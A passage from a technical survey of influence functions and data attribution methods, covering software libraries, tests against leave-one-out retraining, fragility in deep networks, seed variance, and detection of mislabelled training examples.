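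Quirke and colleagues compared methods from different families on a fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The linear datamodelling scores were 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. They advise using whichever method comes closest to full differentiation through training within the available time and hardware.

Their software library, Bergson, contains the first open-source versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar, along with K-FAC, EK-FAC and TRAK. It can store gradients on disk and search them quickly for new queries. Kronfluence, an older library, specialises in K-FAC and EK-FAC. The library dattri offers the widest range of methods for smaller models, including conjugate gradients, LiSSA, Arnoldi iteration, DataInf, LoGra and TracIn. On one machine with eight A100 GPUs, Quirke and colleagues could run EK-FAC on models of up to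 14 billion parameters with Bergson or Kronfluence, and up to 0.77 billion with dattri.

Liu and colleagues released dattri-LLM, a library for larger models, in September 2026. It runs K-FAC and EK-FAC with projected gradients on a 110-billion-parameter model using four H200 GPUs. They found it was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. Each of these comparisons comes from the developers of one of the libraries, so a new user should probably test two libraries on a small version of their own task.

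### Matching a method to the task

The choice of method often depends first on which checkpoints are available. Developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen usually publish only the final parameters. This rules out TracIn, SOURCE and MAGIC for the original training, although anyone who fine-tunes such a model can save checkpoints from that stage. The sizes below are approximate and depend on the hardware.

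| Method | Model size | Number of queries | Checkpoints needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Hessian | Up to about 100,000 parameters, or the last layer of a larger network | Many | Final only |
| Conjugate gradients | Small networks with modest training sets | Few | Final only |
| LiSSA | Up to about 7 billion parameters | Few, at hundreds or thousands of steps each | Final only |
| Arnoldi iteration | Up to hundreds of millions of parameters | Many | Final only |
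| K-FAC, EK-FAC | Up to about 14 billion parameters on one eight-GPU machine, more with projected gradients | Many | Final only |
| DataInf | Large models fine-tuned with LoRA | Many | Final only |
| TRAK, LoGra, TrackStar | Billions of parameters | Many, using stored gradients | Final only, though TRAK can average over several trained models |
| TracIn | Any model whose per-example gradients are affordable | Many, if the gradients are stored | Several |
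| SOURCE | Smaller than for EK-FAC on the same hardware | Several | Several, with a curvature fit at each |
| MAGIC | Hundreds of millions of parameters, or billions when fine-tuning with LoRA | One or a few | A full, exactly repeatable training run |

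## Checking influence scores against retraining

The direct way to check influence scores is to compare them with the results of leave-one-out retraining. This check covers only a sample of training examples and a few queries, and often uses a smaller version of the model.

Anyone who runs such a check has to settle four things:

- Which examples to remove. The highest-scoring ones have effects large enough to measure, but only a random sample shows whether the scores are right in general.
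- Where retraining starts. It can begin from scratch, or from the fitted parameters with a limited number of further steps, which is much cheaper.
- Which queries to use. A test example that the model gets badly wrong can give quite different results from a typical one.
- How to compare the numbers. Pearson correlation measures how closely predicted and actual changes follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation compares only their rankings. Both run from −1 to 1, and neither reveals whether all the predictions are too small by the same factor.

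### The linear datamodelling score

Removing one example from a large training set often changes the model too little to measure. Many tests therefore remove random subsets and compute the linear datamodelling score:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data and train a model on each one.
2. Measure the query's loss under each of these models.
3. Predict each change in loss by adding up the influence scores of the examples left out.
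4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predicted and measured changes, and average or take the median over queries.

The four-point line fit, with three correct points at (1, 1), a mislabelled one at (4, 0) and a query at (1, 1), can serve as a small example. Six different removals give these results:

| Points removed | Predicted change in the query's loss | Actual change | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
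|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | −0.112 | −0.355 | 1 | 2 |
| (4, 0) and one (1, 1) | −0.075 | −0.355 | 2 | 2 |
| (4, 0) and two (1, 1) | −0.037 | −0.355 | 3 | 2 |
| One (1, 1) | +0.037 | +0.040 | 4 | 4 |
| Two (1, 1) | +0.075 | +0.088 | 5 | 5 |
| Three (1, 1) | +0.112 | +0.145 | 6 | 6 |

The first three removals all leave a perfect fit, so they tie at the average rank of 2. The correlation between the two columns of ranks is 0.94, which is a very good linear datamodelling score, yet the predictions in the first three rows are between three and ten times too small. A high score therefore supports using influence to decide which data matter most, but not to estimate how much the loss would change.

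### Models with a single minimum

Influence scores agree best with retraining when the loss is convex. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model to classify the ten handwritten digits and picked a test image that it misclassified. They took the 500 training images with the largest influence scores, removed them one at a time, and retrained the model after each removal. The predicted changes in loss on the test image closely matched the actual changes.

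They also tested a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss has a kink. The loss is max(0, 1 − s), where s measures how far an example lies on the correct side of the boundary. On either side of the kink the loss is a straight line, so its second derivative is zero no matter how close a training example is to the kink. Influence scores computed from this loss greatly overestimated the effect of removing examples. Scores computed from a smoothed copy of the loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining on the original loss, measured over the 100 most influential examples. With much heavier smoothing, the correlation was still 0.91.

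### Removing groups, and the leverage correction

Removing a group of similar examples is a much larger change than the formula assumes. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tried to make the approximation fail. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets, including hospital records, spam emails and handwritten digits. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Some groups shared a feature value or a class, some came from clustering, and others consisted of the examples with the most positive or most negative influence on one query.

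The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predictions were often far off in size. They usually underestimated the effect, except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the query's loss. A likely reason is that the prediction is linear while the loss curves upward, so the loss rises more than predicted and falls less.

The ranking also held for naturally occurring groups. Koh and colleagues took a dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers and predicted the effect of removing all of one worker's examples. The correlation between the predicted effects and those measured by retraining was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of text.

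Most of the remaining error came from the removed examples' curvature, which the influence formula leaves in the Hessian. A one-step Newton estimate uses the same gradients but computes the Hessian from only the remaining examples. Its error depends on third and higher derivatives of the loss, so the estimated parameters are exact for a quadratic loss. On most of the datasets, its estimates were very close to the actual effect of removing the group. It takes a lot of computation because each group requires inverting a different Hessian.

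In some cases there is a shortcut. When the group consists of one point, or several copies of it, and the model is linear, the Newton estimate for the change in a prediction is

Newton estimate = influence estimate / (1 − v),

where v is the combined leverage of the removed copies. This is the same correction that is exact for linear regression. In a fit with one parameter, leverage is simply the share of the total curvature that the removed points contribute. The point (4, 0) contributes 16 of the 19 units, which is why dividing its estimate of 0.133 by 3/19 gave the true rise of 0.842.

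The correction also works when the three correct points are removed together. Their separate predictions add up to a fall in θ of 0.133, and their combined leverage is 3/19. Dividing 0.133 by 1 − 3/19 gives 0.158, which is exactly how far θ falls. Correcting each point for its own leverage of 1/19 and then summing gives 0.140, which is closer than the plain sum but still too small, because each correction doesn't account for the other two removals. Rescaled influence functions, which Rubinstein and Hopkins proposed in 2025, also correct each example separately and sum the results, which takes less computation than correcting for their combined leverage.

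The formula can also rank groups in the wrong order when some have high leverage and others have almost none, because it underestimates their effects by very different factors. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data in which the influence estimate and the Newton estimate had opposite signs. They could not say why the influence estimates did so much better on real datasets than their theory guarantees.

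Summing scores also causes a problem when someone wants the most influential set of a given size. Taking the top-scoring examples ignores how they interact, so near-duplicates can fill the list (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026, *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*).

### Neural networks

The first encouraging result for a neural network came from Koh and Liang's convolutional network of 2,616 parameters, which they trained on a tenth of the digit images for 500,000 steps. For each of the 100 most influential training images, they removed only that image and retrained from the fitted parameters for 30,000 steps. The changes in loss predicted by the influence scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with the changes measured after retraining.

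Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested how far this result extends (*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*). They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and networks small enough for an exact Hessian. They used the test flower with the highest loss and the top sixth of the training examples, and retrained from the fitted parameters. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Replacing the exact Hessian with LiSSA, the stochastic solver, made only a marginal difference, so the solver was not the main cause of the low correlations here.

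They then tested larger image classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For each network they removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time. The Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay were:

| Network | MNIST, highest-loss query | MNIST, median-loss query | CIFAR-10, highest-loss query | CIFAR-10, median-loss query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
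| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each figure comes from a single query, so small differences mean little. The general decline with size is clear, but weight decay has a less consistent effect than the Iris result suggests. When Basu and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.69.

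The choice of training and test images affected the correlation as much as the choice of network did. For the small convolutional network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. It also fell sharply when Basu and colleagues tested training images around the 30th percentile of influence instead of the most influential ones. Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 therefore applies to the top of the ranking, where influence is easiest to predict.

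On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images and a ResNet-50, the correlations between influence scores and retraining results were below 0.15 for both queries tested. These correlations are weak evidence about the scores, because the retraining was too noisy to serve as a reference. When Basu and colleagues continued training for two more passes without removing any image, the loss on one of the two queries fell by 0.679. Removing a single image out of 1.2 million is unlikely to have an effect that could be detected against a change of that size. Any check on a large model should probably include a repeat of the retraining with nothing removed, which takes little extra compute.

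In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argued that the testing procedure may have caused much of the apparent fragility. They ran the Iris experiments 50 times for each network size and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width on the correlation. Basu and colleagues had reported no significance tests. On the larger datasets, however, Epifano and colleagues also saw the correlation fall sharply as networks grew.

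They had two complaints about the method. First, Spearman correlation can hide large errors. They show two networks that both have a correlation of about 0.85, although the predicted changes track the actual ones in only one of them. Second, retraining from the fitted parameters may not produce the nearby solution that the formula describes. On Iris, the query's loss settled smoothly during retraining, but on MNIST it jumped, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum.

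The reply weakens the evidence that depth alone is harmful, but it doesn't overturn the broader finding. Epifano and colleagues computed influence for the last layer only and retrained only that layer. Training the last layer alone is a convex problem however deep the network is, so their Iris result may not carry over to scores for all the parameters. They concluded that the accuracy of influence functions in large networks remains unclear.

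### Five sources of disagreement

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the difference between influence scores and retraining results into five parts. Each part is the difference between two successive ways of calculating the effect of removing an example, starting with retraining from scratch and ending with the computed influence score.

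1. The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from scratch and retraining from the fitted parameters. A strictly convex loss has one minimum, so both end in the same place. A network with more parameters than training examples has many minima, and its starting point affects which one it reaches.
2. The proximity gap comes from damping. Using H + λI in place of H is equivalent to adding a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the fitted parameters, which keeps the new model close to the old one.
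3. The non-convergence gap appears when training stops before a minimum. Retraining without an example then also continues the unfinished training, and much of the change in the model has nothing to do with the missing example.
4. The linearisation error comes from extrapolating along a straight line from an infinitesimal change in weight to a full removal.
5. The solver error comes from computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product only approximately.

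The undamped four-point fit has only a linearisation error. The influence formula predicts that removing (4, 0) will raise θ by 0.133, but retraining without the point raises it by 0.842. Damping of 1 adds a proximity gap, because it corresponds to a penalty on moving θ away from its original value. Retraining with that penalty raises θ by 0.361, and the damped influence formula predicts 0.110.

Bae and colleagues measured the five parts on logistic regressions, image classifiers, an autoencoder and a small language model. For each model, they deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, and measured how much the training-set outputs changed at each stage. All five parts were small for logistic regression. For neural networks, the linearisation and solver errors were usually at least ten times smaller than the first three parts. The non-convergence gap was the largest part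 for the language model, a two-layer transformer whose training they stopped after ten passes to avoid overfitting.

Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced all five parts. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Removing a larger share of the data sharply increased the linearisation error. Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between these errors and network depth, which agrees more with the null result on Iris than with Basu and colleagues' account.

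If linearisation and solver errors are small, the scores must be good approximations of something other than retraining. Bae and colleagues call this quantity the proximal Bregman response function. It gives the parameters θ that minimise

average of D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖².

Here θₛ are the parameters where training stopped, f is the network's output, and the average is over all training inputs. D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far a new output has moved from the old one. It equals the actual change in loss minus the change predicted from the slope of the loss at the old output. When the loss is half the squared error, D is half the squared distance between the two outputs.

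The first term of the objective keeps the predictions on the training set close to their current values. The second raises the loss on the removed example z, and the third keeps the parameters from moving far. Minimising the objective therefore makes the trained model fit z less well but otherwise changes it as little as possible, whereas retraining from scratch doesn't constrain the new model to stay close to the old one.

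A short derivation shows why influence scores match this quantity. At θₛ, the first and third terms are both at their minimum, so θₛ is the best solution before z is removed, even if training stopped early. The second derivative of the first term at that point is the Gauss–Newton matrix G. The residual part of the Hessian drops out, because the first term treats the network's own outputs as its targets and it fits them perfectly. To first order, removing z therefore moves the parameters by

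(1/n) (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θₛ),

which is the damped Gauss–Newton influence formula. For squared error or the usual classification loss, one can also compute the first term by replacing every training label with the model's own prediction, then continuing training from θₛ.

On MNIST, Bae and colleagues compared influence scores with each of the three targets. The Spearman correlations were:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the fitted parameters | Proximal Bregman response function |
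|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The Pearson correlations differ in the same way. For the fully connected network, influence scores had a correlation of −0.55 with retraining from scratch and 0.98 with the proximal Bregman response function. The correlations with retraining are much lower than Koh and Liang's 0.86, partly because Bae and colleagues removed random examples, most of which have little influence. Correlations over about 20 examples are also imprecise, so the negative values are not good evidence that the scores are inversely related to the actual effects of removing examples.

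Part of the agreement in the last column is built in, since the influence formula is a first-order approximation of that quantity. The high correlations confirm that the linearisation and the solver work well, which helps in developing better algorithms, but they are not evidence that the scores predict retraining. Anyone who plans to delete data and train a new model needs such predictions, though Bae and colleagues argue that many applications, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* adopts the proximal Bregman response function as the target for large language models, where the Hessian can be singular, in which case removing an example has no unique solution.

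### How predictions decay over further training

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) proved that the influence formula doesn't need a convex loss. If the gradient is zero at the fitted parameters and the Hessian has an inverse there, a slightly reweighted loss also has a point of zero gradient nearby, and the formula correctly estimates where it is. But a new training run isn't guaranteed to end at that point.

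The Hessian's near-zero and negative eigenvalues are a more practical obstacle. In the ResNet that Schioppa and colleagues studied, the most negative eigenvalue was about −5, and the regularisation, around 0.0001, was far too small to make it positive. They suggest using Arnoldi iteration to find the directions with the largest eigenvalues and letting the parameters change only along those.

Some researchers consider the divergence of training runs the most serious limitation of influence functions. Suppose two runs are identical except that one gives an example slightly more weight. Each training step multiplies the existing difference between their parameters by roughly I − ηH, where η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian of the loss, and adds a new contribution from the reweighted example. The multiplication shrinks the difference in directions where the loss curves upward, as long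 as the learning rate is not too high, and increases it in directions where the loss curves downward. If η times the downward curvature stayed at 0.001, a difference would grow about 22,000-fold over 10,000 steps. Influence functions rely on a linear approximation that only works while the two runs remain close, so it eventually fails.

Schioppa and colleagues proved an upper bound on how fast the runs can separate and reported that experiments with BERT, a language model, and ResNets came close to the bound. Even with every source of randomness fixed, influence predictions became less accurate as training continued. They concluded that influence functions can predict the result of fine-tuning on a reweighted loss for a limited number of steps, but generally not the result of full retraining. A fair test of the scores would therefore use short fine-tuning runs. Schioppa and colleagues also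 recommend using the scores within this limit, to correct a wrong prediction by taking a few training steps on the examples that influenced it.

### Random seeds

The measured effect of removing an example can vary between retraining runs, because a network's final parameters also depend on its random initial values and the order of its training data, both usually set by a random seed. Two runs on identical data can give quite different losses on the same query, so the difference between one run with an example and one run without it combines the example's effect with chance.

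The effect of one example also gets smaller as the dataset grows. Deleting an example changes its weight by 1/150 on Iris and by about 1/60,000 on the full MNIST training set. Suppose a query's loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, and removing an example changes the average loss by 0.0001. To estimate this change with a standard error of half its size, a researcher would need 80,000 runs with the example and another 80,000 without it.

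Leave-one-out retraining is highly sensitive to this randomness, according to Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), as cited by Sindlinger and colleagues. One response is to treat attribution scores as random variables, which have a spread as well as an average. Tailor and colleagues report that Nguyen and colleagues (2023) do this.

The scores also vary between runs. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on part of MNIST under two data orders that differed only in the positions of two images of the same class. One of these images received a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later. Across runs with different shuffles, the sets of examples that influence functions, TRAK and TracIn picked out overlapped poorly.

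Panda and colleagues redefine influence as a hypothesis test. The test compares the query's loss across many models trained with a set of examples and many trained without it. The set is influential if someone who sees only one of these losses can tell which group it came from. The average effect alone doesn't capture this. If removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs, the average effects are equal. But a developer who will retrain once would do better to remove the first example, while one who will train many models and keep the best would rather remove the second.

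In general, such a comparison requires a curve that plots false alarms against missed detections. Panda and colleagues prove that when training consists of many similar steps, this curve approaches the one for two normal distributions of equal width. A single number, μ, can then describe influence. Its size is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations, and its sign gives the direction of the effect. If an effect is smaller than the variation between seeds, μ is small, even if a large experiment could detect the effect reliably.

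Estimating μ directly would take hundreds of training runs, but the f-INE algorithm uses only one. At each step, it compares the query's gradient with the gradients of two random batches, one that includes the set and one that excludes it. It uses these comparisons in place of separate training runs, but successive steps of one run are not independent, and the algorithm can reduce this dependence but not remove it.

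### Fixing the seed and the data order

The alternative is to fix the initial parameters and data order, then ask how the model from one particular run would have differed if that run had skipped one example. This effect has a definite value, apart from tiny differences in computer arithmetic, and MAGIC differentiates it exactly. MAGIC's score of 0.98 on a fine-tuned GPT-2 shows that such predictions can be very accurate.

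An exact derivative still has to extrapolate to a full removal, and longer training makes this harder. Deng and colleagues measured this with the narrowest possible removal, leaving one example out of one training step and repeating the rest of the run unchanged. They compared the results with scores from their method for the AdamW optimiser:

| Model and data | Spearman correlation at the highest learning rate tested | At the lowest |
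|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.205 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.090 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.734 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, instruction data | 0.276 | 0.665 |

A higher learning rate makes every step larger and the straight-line approximation less accurate. Errors also build up over the steps after the removal, so predictions were more accurate for removed examples that came near the end of training. Both patterns fit Schioppa and colleagues' account of diverging runs.

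Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC on language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. The training data were half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. The queries required adding and then multiplying, an order that never occurred in training. On the full run of the 86-million-parameter model, the capped gradients gave linear datamodelling scores of 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds. Neither score was distinguishable from chance with only 12 retrained subsets per seed.

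Short windows worked much better. On a 152-million-parameter model, Lee and colleagues used four checkpoints saved before, during and after the model learned the skill. They scored the next 100 steps of training from each checkpoint and retrained on 48 subsets. The median score over eight queries was at least 0.86 in all four windows and at least 0.99 in three. Simple inner products of gradients at one checkpoint scored near zero on the same subsets. The useful range was narrow, however. For the smaller model, a 400-step window with smaller batches scored −0.08.

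Accurate scores for one training run were almost no help in predicting influence in another. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text under a different seed, batch size or optimiser, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was between −0.01 and 0.09. A list of the most influential individual blocks could explain what happened in that run but would be a poor guide to which blocks to remove before the next one.

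Patterns across whole categories of data did carry over. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts consistently made up 2.1 to 2.6 times their normal share of both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks. To test whether the model depended on these categories, Lee and colleagues deleted the same amount of data from each category in turn and trained for eight passes over the rest. The model solved none of the 200 test problems when worked examples were deleted, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. Deleting arithmetic facts reduced the number to 126, while deleting either of the other two kinds of arithmetic data made little difference.

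## Finding mislabelled training examples

Finding wrong labels is an easier task for influence scores than predicting the result of retraining, because only the order of the examples matters. Scores that are ten times too small still work if the wrong labels come out near the top of the list. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a model on the data as they are, wrong labels included.
2. Score every training example.
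3. Sort the examples so that the most suspicious come first.
4. Have a person check the labels from the top down, until errors become rare or the budget runs out.
5. Correct the wrong labels, or delete examples that nobody can label with confidence, and train again.

Some methods skip the fourth step and delete every example that scores above a cutoff. This saves labour but also discards every correctly labelled example above the cutoff.

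### Self-influence or a clean validation set

The first choice is which loss to measure. Self-influence uses the training example's own loss:

self-influence = (1/n) ∇L(z, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The self-influence of a training example z is the predicted rise in the loss on z if z is removed from the training set. For a correctly labelled example, the loss rises little, because the model can usually predict the label from similar examples. A wrong label conflicts with the labels of similar examples, so the model fits it only because it is in the training set, and the loss rises sharply when the example is removed.

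Self-influence measures how much a training example affects the model's loss on that same example, so computing it requires no clean data. A mislabelled example gets a large positive score because it helps the model reproduce its own wrong label. If the loss curves upward in every direction (that is, the Hessian is positive definite), the score is never negative, so only its size is informative. Exact self-influence needs one inverse-Hessian-vector product per example. Many studies therefore use TracIn, which needs only the squared length of the example's gradient at each checkpoint.

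The alternative is to average each example's influence scores over a validation set with trusted labels. A mislabelled example should get a negative score, because removing it should lower the validation loss. One inverse-Hessian-vector product is enough for the whole dataset, since the average validation gradient is a single vector. But someone has to check the validation labels first, and positive and negative scores can cancel in the average.

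Suppose a photo of a cat is labelled "dog". Training on it makes the model more likely to predict "dog", so its influence scores might total −6 over the validation cats and +6 over the validation dogs. These sum to zero, the same as for a photo with no influence. Adding the absolute values of the two class totals gives 12, but a useful photo of a dog that scores +10 on dogs and −2 on cats also gets 12. The lowest class total separates the two photos, since it is −6 for the mislabelled cat and −2 for the dog.

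Cancellation can also affect the whole dataset. The training gradients sum to zero at a minimum of the training loss. If the validation set resembles the training set and the model fits both about equally well, the average validation gradient is also close to zero. Every training example's score then shrinks towards zero, whether or not its label is correct.

### Training loss and self-influence on four points

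The simplest detector sorts the examples by training loss. The four-point line fit shows how this can fail. Its wrong point, (4, 0), has the lowest loss of the four, but nine times the self-influence of the others:

| Training point | Training loss | Self-influence | Loss under a line fitted without the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each (1, 1) | 0.355 | 0.037 | 0.395 |
| (4, 0) | 0.199 | 0.336 | 8.000 |

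The mislabelled point has pulled the line towards itself, but its gradient is still three times as large as the others', and self-influence widens this gap because it scales with the square of the gradient.

Self-influence is meant to predict the quantity in the last column. Removing (4, 0) raises the loss on it by 7.80, far more than its self-influence of 0.336, but self-influence ranks the examples in the right order. Cross-validation also leaves examples out of training, and is a serious alternative. It splits the data into, say, ten parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the other nine. Ten training runs give a held-out loss for every example, without a Hessian or a linear approximation. Influence scores are worth computing only if they work better than held-out predictions or take less compute.

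High self-influence marks examples that the rest of the data do not support, which can be correct but unusual examples as well as mislabelled ones. If the true relation rose and then fell again, (4, 0) would be a correct observation, but every number in the table would be the same.

Repeated errors are also harder to detect by self-influence. If the training set contains the wrong point twice, each copy has only 2.25 times the self-influence of a correct point, because the loss on one copy stays low as long as the other remains. With three copies, the wrong and correct points have the same self-influence. Their influence on a trusted validation point at (1, 1) still distinguishes them, because wrong points have negative scores and correct points have positive ones, however many copies there are. A clean validation set is therefore most useful when the same mistake recurs.

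### Tests with randomly flipped labels

To test a detector, researchers usually take a dataset they trust, change some labels at random, and see how many of the changes the detector finds. Koh and Liang did this with the Enron1 spam dataset. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 emails and trained a logistic regression on the emails' word counts. They then simulated a person who checks emails in a given order and corrects any flipped label. They compared ordering the emails by self-influence, by training loss and at random, and repeated the experiment 40 times with different flips.

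Checking by self-influence found the flipped labels sooner than either alternative, and accuracy on 1,035 test emails recovered faster. The formula for self-influence may explain why it did better than training loss. In logistic regression, the loss on an email depends only on how far the predicted probability is from the label. Self-influence squares that distance and multiplies it by a factor that is large for emails with an unusual mix of words. Such emails, like the point (4, 0), can pull the model towards their own labels and so keep their loss low.

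In neural networks, the choice of influence method clearly affects how many wrong labels are found. Panda and colleagues mislabelled a random 20% of the MNIST digits, trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units, and ranked the images by self-influence under four methods. They measured recall, the share of the wrong labels found, at each point down the list. On average, recall with their own method, f-INE, was 3.83% higher than with influence functions and 13.85% higher than with TRAK, but only 0.05% higher than with TracIn. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, f-INE led influence functions by 14.04% and TRAK by 10.21%, and again performed about as well as TracIn.

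f-INE's steadier scores therefore added almost nothing to the detection of randomly flipped labels, perhaps because these errors are easy to find without them. TracIn appears to be a better choice than f-INE for this task because it is simpler.

Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri (2025), in *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, tested language classifiers with scores computed on a validation set. They flipped 20% of the labels in tasks from GLUE, a collection of English-language benchmarks, and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, with LoRA. They report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. The averages over five runs, with the smaller of two LoRA sizes, were:

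| Method | Paraphrases (MRPC) | Questions and answers (QNLI) | Duplicate questions (QQP) | Film reviews (SST-2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence formula with full gradients | 0.832 | 0.794 | 0.807 | 0.802 |
| DataInf | 0.789 | 0.753 | 0.723 | 0.934 |
| A random subset of each gradient's entries | 0.825 | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.935 |
| Inner products of gradients | 0.687 | 0.639 | 0.666 | 0.814 |
| LiSSA, 10 steps | 0.665 | 0.498 | 0.578 | 0.509 |

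DataInf did better than plain inner products on all four tasks, so even a rough curvature correction helped. It did worse than the full formula on three tasks and much better on the fourth. Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri suggest that full gradients contain redundant information that can harm the scores, which would also explain why their own method, the random subset, lost so little. Some of the differences are within the variation between runs, since DataInf's result on QNLI had a standard deviation of 0.144. LiSSA's poor results are weak evidence against the method, because ten steps are far fewer than Klochkov and Liu's rules require.

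The choice between self-influence and validation scores has had its own comparison. Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, used TracIn to compute four signals:

- self-influence
- marginal influence, the plain sum of the scores over a validation set
- average absolute influence, which drops the signs before averaging
- GD-class, which adds the scores class by class and keeps the lowest total

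The experiments used a tenth of each of three image datasets and three tables of numerical data, with 10% of the training examples corrupted. The image experiments fine-tuned pre-trained networks, and the table experiments trained new ones. Each signal flagged as many examples as there were errors, a number that nobody knows in practice. Every test ran with five random seeds.

Self-influence was the best signal for detecting labels flipped uniformly at random, on both kinds of data. Marginal influence was the worst, which Myrtakis and colleagues attribute to cancellation. GD-class avoids some of the cancellation but did not beat self-influence, even though it used a clean validation set.

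Self-influence was worse at finding mislabelled examples in two situations that are common in real data. Its performance fell as errors became rarer, from 30% of the labels down to 1%. It also did much worse when all the errors were in one class, especially in networks trained from scratch. Myrtakis and colleagues link the second result to the first, since mislabelling one class produces fewer errors overall. Another cause may be that many errors of the same kind make each one look normal, as the repeated wrong points in the line fit suggest.

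None of the four signals could reliably find anomalies, meaning examples whose inputs are out of place. Myrtakis and colleagues added pictures of clothing to a set of digit images and gave them all one of the digit labels. A ResNet-20 learned to give these pictures that label with 100% accuracy, and no signal separated them from the rest. Once the network has learned the group, removing one picture changes little because the others support the same label. The signals also missed images corrupted with stripes or altered brightness.

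The signals were less consistent at finding examples of a rare class. They worked in a dataset with two classes but almost never in datasets with more. Yet on one of the larger datasets, self-influence from the first pass through the data identified every rare-class example, which adding up the scores over later passes had obscured.

### Cheaper detectors

Training loss takes almost no extra compute, because the training program already calculates it. Its main weakness is that large networks eventually memorise wrong labels, after which the loss on those examples is near zero. Their gradients are also near zero, so self-influence at the final checkpoint fails for the same reason. Both methods should therefore work better on a model that has not finished training, or when averaged over the course of training.

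*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) scores each training example by its area under the margin, which is its average margin over all passes through the data. The margin is the logit of the example's assigned class minus the largest other logit, where logits are the raw scores that a classifier gives each class before turning them into probabilities. If a bird is labelled "dog", the other birds push the network towards "bird", so the margin stays negative until the network memorises the label. A low average therefore suggests that the example is mislabelled.

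They also found a way to set the cutoff without clean data. Before training, they move a random sample of the examples into an extra, fake class. In a dataset with ten classes, the sample is one example in eleven, so that the fake class is as common as the real ones. Every example in the fake class is mislabelled, so its margin shows what a memorised label looks like in this dataset. Any other example with a margin below the 99th percentile of the fake class counts as mislabelled. A second run with a different sample checks the examples that were in the fake class during the first run. Both runs stop about halfway through normal training, before the network memorises much, so together they take about as much computation as one ordinary run.

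When labels were flipped uniformly at random, the method usually had the highest precision (the share of flagged examples that are truly mislabelled) and the highest recall of the methods that Pleiss and colleagues compared. Two of the others sorted examples by their loss at the end of training. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels flipped, a network trained on all the data had a test error of 43.3%. Removing the flagged examples cut this to 12.5%, close to the 9.7% of a network trained on only the correct labels. The rankings were very stable, with a Spearman correlation of 98% between different network designs, whereas influence rankings can change even when only the order of the training data changes.

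The method fails when errors are frequent and systematic. If 40% of birds are labelled "dog", the network learns to give every bird a probability of about 40% for "dog". The mislabelled birds then have much higher margins than the examples in the fake class, so the cutoff misses them. When 40% of CIFAR-10 labels were moved to the neighbouring class, removing the flagged examples reduced the test error only from 43.7% to 41.3%. Pleiss and colleagues included no influence method in their comparison, so these figures show how well the method works but not whether it is better than influence methods.

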